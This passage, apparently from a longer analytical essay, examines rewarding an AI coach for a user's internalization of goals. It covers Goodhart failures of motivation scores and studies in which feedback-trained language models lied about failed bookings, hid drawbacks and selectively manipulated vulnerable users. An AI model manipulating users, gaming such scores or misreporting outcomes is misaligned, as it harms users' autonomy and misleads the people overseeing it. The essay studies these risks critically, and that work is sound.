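Let *I(θ)* measure, from 0 to 1, how fully Maya has internalized the new goal, and let the coach's reward be *I(θ)* at the end of the coaching. In the three conversations, *I(θ)* is 0 for the starting Maya and 1 for the changed Maya. The coach therefore gets 0 for leaving her alone and the maximum reward for a single push in the last conversation. Changing her earlier would also raise its reward. The calculation leaves out her −100, so her objections affect the reward only if they hinder the coach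 from changing her.

A reward for internalization is worse than final reward in one respect, because final reward at least depends on what the changed Maya thinks of the coach's actions. If she had come to love running but was appalled by how the coach had talked to her, she could give those messages a low score. The coach would still get full marks under a reward for internalization.

The usual remedies don't fit either. If the company forbids the coach to influence Maya, it can't also reward the coach for influencing her, so it would have to give up either the constraint or the reward. It could subtract points for her displeasure, but then it would have to decide which version of Maya counts, which means choosing among the same eight objectives again. These problems would arise even if the company could measure internalization perfectly, which it can't.

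The change can also outlast the reward. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for a system's own objectives becoming part of a user's preferences through long interaction. In case B, the coach would be rewarded for the faster replies Maya's employer wants, and Maya would come to want them herself. If she then switched to a coach with no link to her employer and no aim except to serve her preferences, it would find that she wanted an empty inbox before bed and would help her to have one.

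Rewarding a coach for getting a user to internalize a goal isn't always wrong. Omar asked his coach to make him care about fitness, so that change is the service he requested. But the reward formula for his coach would be the same as for Maya's, with a different goal filled in. The company can't tell from the formula whether a user agreed to the change, so it has to establish that before it switches the reward on.

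## What goes wrong when a coach is rewarded for measured internalization

Nobody can directly observe how fully Maya has internalized a goal. To reward a coach for internalization, a company needs a number, and the easiest way to get one is to ask Maya why she pursues the goal.

Psychologists have short questionnaires for this. In *The Mediation Effect of Eudaimonic Well-Being*, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they pursued each of their goals for fun (intrinsic), for its importance (identified), out of guilt or shame (introjected) and because of other people's expectations (external). Researchers often combine the ratings into the *relative autonomy index*, which resembles the self-concordance score but weights the ratings differently:

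relative autonomy index = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

The two ends of Deci and Ryan's continuum count double. On scales of 1 to 7, the index runs from −18 to +18.

### Two outcomes with the same score

Suppose Maya runs mostly for an insurance discount and feels like a slob when she misses a run. The table shows her current ratings and two possible sets of ratings after six months with a coach.

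| Reason for running | Before coaching | Outcome with less guilt | Outcome with the same guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Introjected | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Identified | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Intrinsic | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Relative autonomy index | −10 | +1 | +1 |

The index rises by 11 points either way, so the coach would get the same reward. But in the outcome where Maya's guilt is unchanged, eight of those points come from her caring less about the discount. The insurer may have ended the scheme, in which case the coach did nothing to produce those eight points. Maya now thinks running matters, but she still feels just as guilty on days she doesn't run.

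The weights also allow a coach to raise the index by replacing one kind of pressure with another. If Maya's external rating falls from 6 to 4 while her guilt rating rises from 5 to 7, her index goes up by two points. This is defensible as a description of her motivation, because Deci and Ryan regard guilt as one step closer to internalization than working for a discount. But if the coach is rewarded for increases in the index, it has an incentive to replace the discount with guilt.

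Maya's index could rise even if she stopped caring about running altogether. If she rated every reason 1, her index would be 0, ten points higher than when she started.

Some versions of the index would register this. *Perceived physical literacy and subjective wellbeing in university students* weights six types of motivation from +3 to −3, with −3 for *amotivation*, or having no real intention to act. *Motivational Influences on Health, Well-Being, and Lifestyle* replaces intrinsic motivation with integration. A company could therefore pick whichever formula made its coach look best and still call the result a relative autonomy index.

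### Is one score enough?

The case for a single score depends on the types of motivation lining up on a continuum from controlled to autonomous. If they do, adding the scores for each type shows roughly where a person stands. *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum* supports the continuum with data from several American and Russian samples, though it favours adding the scores without weights. *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory* draws the opposite conclusion from a work questionnaire and a study questionnaire, and argues against using the single score at all.

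Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2020), in *A review and empirical comparison of motivation scoring methods*, accept the continuum but doubt the index. Researchers have published no evidence for its weights, and scores that subtract some answers from others tend to be unreliable. The index also hides the separate effect of each reason. In a study of competitive swimmers, introjection predicted who would still be swimming after one year but not after two. External pressure made no clear difference in the first year but was associated with dropping out over two years. When Howard and colleagues compared scoring methods in six samples, the results generally favoured methods that keep the types of motivation separate.

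They also cite evidence that the index predicts outcomes just as well without the weights. The choice may hardly matter to a researcher, but it matters a great deal for a coach's reward, because without weights the coach gains nothing by replacing two points of outside pressure with two points of guilt. A researcher is measuring people who have no particular reason to distort the score, whereas a company has to consider what its coach could do to raise it.

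The ratings are also noisy. When people answered the questionnaire in *Motivational Influences on Health, Well-Being, and Lifestyle* twice, their two scores for each type of reason except amotivation correlated at between 0.55 and 0.71. If the correlation is 0.6, ratings differ between users with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the errors in the four ratings are independent, then a single index has a standard error of about 3 points and the change between two indexes has a standard error of about 4. A rise of 4 points could therefore easily be chance, though Maya's rise of 11 probably isn't.

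### When the score becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more broadly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and all four could affect a coach rewarded for the index.

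*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A score is partly internalization and partly luck, so anyone who selects high scores also selects luck. A coach could exploit this by introducing goals mainly to people who gave unusually low answers at the start. If scores on two occasions correlate at 0.6, someone who begins ten points below average will typically be only six points below it next time, a gain of four points without any coaching.

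*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure works in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes, like a wind gauge that is accurate in a breeze but reads too low in a hurricane. Among goals that take some effort, people with higher scores have probably internalized more. But the very highest scores may come from goals that take no effort. If the coach suggests that Maya stroll in the sun whenever she feels like it, she might honestly rate fun at 7, importance at 5, and guilt and pressure at 1. Her index would be 16, which she is unlikely to reach with a difficult goal.

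In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the measure without affecting the thing it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who improves grades by changing them. The coach could similarly have Maya finish the sentence "I run because..." every evening before the questionnaire and praise her when she mentions her health, so that she has the right answer ready. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in language models. If better answers happen to be longer, training can produce answers that are longer but no better.

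Dependence on the coach also breaks the causal link, though less severely. Maya may enjoy running because she tells the coach about each run afterwards. She could truthfully rate her enjoyment at 6 and still stop running within a month of losing the coach.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the measure. According to a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A coach that earns points for replacing outside pressure with shame has a similar incentive to make users feel guilty, even if it has no aims of its own. Users can exploit the measure too. Maya would probably claim to love running if her insurer tied her discount to the index.

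The damage from rewarding measured internalization depends on the kind of errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, higher scores still tend to go with more of the goal, though the link weakens. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large successes, higher scores among the top scores tend to go with less of the goal.

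Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of its coach. In 990 of them, users' scores rise by up to 10 points because users have internalized the goal. The other ten versions teach users which answers score well, and scores rise by 12 points with no internalization. If the company keeps the 100 highest-scoring versions, 90 of them produce internalization, but if it keeps only the top ten, all of them just teach users the answers.

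### Internalization that is real and still wrong

Better measurement would help with all these failures. A company could keep the four ratings separate, give no reward if guilt rises, and check whether Maya keeps running, which would at least distinguish her two outcomes.

Even a perfect measure of internalization would reward a coach for internalization that is real but came about improperly. Suppose that in case B the coach wins Maya over without ever mentioning her sleep or her mornings with her children. She would fill in the questionnaire truthfully, and the coach would get full marks.

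A perfect measure of internalization might be a more dangerous reward than a bad questionnaire, because a coach tuned on it becomes good at changing people, whereas one tuned on the questionnaire may only learn to get users to give high-scoring answers.

Self-determination theory offers the best defence of the reward. If people fully internalize a goal only with autonomy support, a coach could earn the full reward only by treating them well. This may be right about crude pressure, but leaving out the reasons against a goal doesn't put pressure on anyone. And if respectful and controlling messages lead to almost the same level of autonomous motivation, as they did in the pandemic experiment, the reward gives a coach very little incentive to choose the respectful ones.

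### What models learn from users' approval

The closest evidence on how training might go comes from language models that learn from users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers tuned the model on those ratings over several rounds.

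Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user it had succeeded. In the situation most like coaching, users were wondering whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead. The simulated users then had a good experience and rated the model more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but when a coach introduces a goal, a user could similarly hesitate, change their mind and then approve.

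The model also learned whom to manipulate. In therapy-like conversations about harmful habits, the researchers made as few as 2% of the users gullible or overdependent, and only those users approved when the model encouraged their habits. After training, the model encouraged those users' habits but behaved appropriately with almost everyone else.

A made-up example shows why a company might miss this. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 0.8 on average, while the vulnerable 2% rate it 0.2 and rate encouragement 0.9. Giving everyone good advice produces an average rating of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788. Giving the vulnerable users encouragement instead raises the average to 0.802. Training favours this change, but hardly anyone watching the average would notice it.

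The remedies in the experiment worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task it led the trained model to stop lying and start talking users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly found nothing wrong. When made to write out its reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so an auditor couldn't rely on its explanations either.

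These are old results from small models and simulated users. The Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size, behaved similarly. The results show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so in a commercial coach.

*Who's in Charge?* provides evidence about what real users approve of. It examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the model's, or take over decisions that ought to express her values. The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, was possible in 0.076% of conversations. But at least a moderate risk of one of these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% on health and wellness, where many coaches operate.

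The same researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with any of the three risks. But ratings were much lower than average when users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. Ratings were still above average when users had taken on false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

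This is a correlation, and the people who rate conversations may not be typical. Users rated whole conversations, so nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The correlation still suggests that raw approval would be a poor training target. An internalization score also relies on the user's judgement, and she may be just as pleased with a goal when she doesn't know how she came to hold it.

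Developers rarely need to use raw approval. They can train a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people would prefer, and include standards such as honesty. The researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to bring out the three problems. For each prompt, they took replies from a pool of 32 and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly did not much change how often problematic replies appeared. The preference model therefore didn't favor such replies, as users apparently did, but it provided little protection against them.

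These studies provide little evidence about relationships that last for months. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe *social reward hacking*, in which an AI system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences or perceptions in ways that bring the system short-term reward but harm the person's long-term psychological wellbeing. The reward might be a longer conversation or a better rating. Their argument is conceptual, but they point out that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so studies of single conversations may underestimate an AI system's influence. They think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

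Internalization doesn't fit this definition neatly, because it is a long-term result and may be good for the user, but the same social cues could produce it. If Maya takes up running partly to please a coach she has grown fond of, and later decides that running matters to her, the coach earns its reward through her affection. A company could avoid every short-term reward that Kirk and colleagues mention and still encourage a coach to earn its reward this way.

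### Measuring after the coach has gone

One remedy is to withdraw the coach and wait before asking Maya anything. In *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts argues that an app for changing behaviour should leave people able to manage without it, and that falling use can be a sign of success. Some apps instead call inactive users lazy or show them an offended cartoon character. Alberts and two co-authors had earlier reviewed 15 papers that applied self-determination theory to such technology, and 11 of the papers tried to make people enjoy the app rather than internalize the behaviour.

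A company could take the coach away for three months, then send users the questionnaire and base the reward on their answers. By then, users would probably no longer give answers just because the coach had taught them to, and a user who ran only to spend time with the coach would probably have stopped running.

The drawback is that training becomes slow and imprecise. A single score covers hundreds of messages, so it gives little indication of which ones helped. Users who have lost interest may not reply. The company also gives up three months of income from each user, although Alberts suggests that subscriptions could include a "graduation" phase in which support tapers off.

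Guilt could persist even if the coach's results are checked later. If runners are like the swimmers in the study that Howard and colleagues describe, those driven by guilt would still be running after three months, or even a year, and may by then have found better-sounding reasons for it. Real internalization that came about improperly would also pass the check, however long the delay. Waiting also makes the coach's reward depend on later results, which in the changing-reward model can make slow influence worthwhile.

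### Asking again after telling her

After the coaching, a company could also tell Maya that the coach had earned points for getting her to care about running, and tell her who had chosen that goal and who stood to gain. She could then reread the messages and answer the questions again. If her index fell from +1 to −7, the company shouldn't count the earlier score as a success.

The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* give this some support, since users approved much less when they had noticed a problem. Kirk and colleagues similarly want systems that help users recognize patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse if they were aware of them.

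Disclosure could spoil some good results. Maya might be so annoyed at being targeted that she gives up a habit that suits her, even if the coach gave her only honest reasons. Sponsors will also dislike paying for a goal that users then disown. The company could reduce the shock by disclosing the reward at the start as well, which it ought to do anyway.

The remedy fails if the coach has changed Maya enough that she no longer minds, like Pettigrew's contented father. It also fails if the company uses her second set of answers, given after disclosure, as the reward. The coach would then be rewarded for preparing her for the disclosure, perhaps by joking every week that it is trying to turn her into a runner. The jokes would make the eventual disclosure less surprising, while sounding like openness. Her answers after disclosure are more useful if they never reach the training data.

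### Rewarding how the coach behaves

A more direct approach is to reward the coach for treating Maya properly, whatever she ends up wanting. A grader could check whether the coach's reasons were true, whether it mentioned the drawbacks, and whether it dropped the subject when she said no. The coach would get full marks for an honest conversation even if she then decided against running. This is the only remedy that directly assesses how a change came about, so the grader can mark down improper methods even when they produce real internalization.

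A courteous coach that never helps anyone would also get full marks. Grading takes time and money, and someone or something has to read very private conversations. The grader also needs the whole history, because it takes weeks of conversations to reveal that a coach habitually repeats only Maya's enthusiasm.

Goodhart's law also applies to a score for conduct. Williams and colleagues' filter caught blatant encouragement of harmful habits but often missed subtler steering. A coach might learn to mention each drawback in a way that satisfies the grader but has no effect on Maya. However, the model in their experiment was still rewarded for users' approval. A coach that wasn't rewarded for Maya's agreement would have much less incentive to evade the grader, so the experiment is only weak evidence against rewarding conduct alone.

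### Taking away the incentive to change her

A company could also design the reward so that changing Maya never raises it, for example by having strangers rate the coach's messages. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses as it can a user's.

This remedy would disadvantage people like Omar, because it would not reward his coach for getting better at bringing about the change he asked for. The company might make an exception for him, but it would then need one of the other remedies for his case. Williams and colleagues also doubt that any existing proposal for removing such incentives is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

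A coach can still influence users' goals without this incentive, since a language model can imitate guilt trips or follow an operator's instructions. A company can also easily restore the incentive by accident. If it trains 20 versions of its coach without rewarding any change in users, then sells the version whose users show the most internalization, it has still selected for that change.

### Not rewarding internalization at all

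The simplest remedy is for the company to leave internalization out of the reward and out of its choice between versions of the coach. This seems right as a default for goals that the coach or a sponsor introduced. It avoids the main danger, which is that the coach will learn in training to instil goals by methods nobody chose or checked. Maya loses little, because the coach can still learn to explain things well and help her with goals she already has.

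Omar loses more, because his coach may remain mediocre at the thing he wants from it. If the company stops asking users why they run, it may also fail to notice that they run only out of guilt. Alberts thinks developers need to look beyond how often people use an app, but a company that gives up on measuring motivation may fall back on that measure.

Removing measured internalization from a coach's reward helps only if nothing else in the reward encourages the same change, and usually something else does. A coach tuned on renewals might learn to make Maya care about running because runners renew. One tuned on approval might do so because users who adopt a goal give better ratings. The employer could reward the vendor for faster evening replies, which could encourage internalization without mentioning it.

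For Omar, the company could reward honest conduct and keep the delayed questionnaire, with the disclosure, as a check. An outside auditor could hold the results and tell the company only whether something seemed wrong. That would preserve most of the value of measuring internalization, but not indefinitely, because each time the company retrains a failed coach and resubmits it, it selects slightly for coaches that pass. So the auditor would have to change the questions occasionally and read some of the conversations behind the answers.
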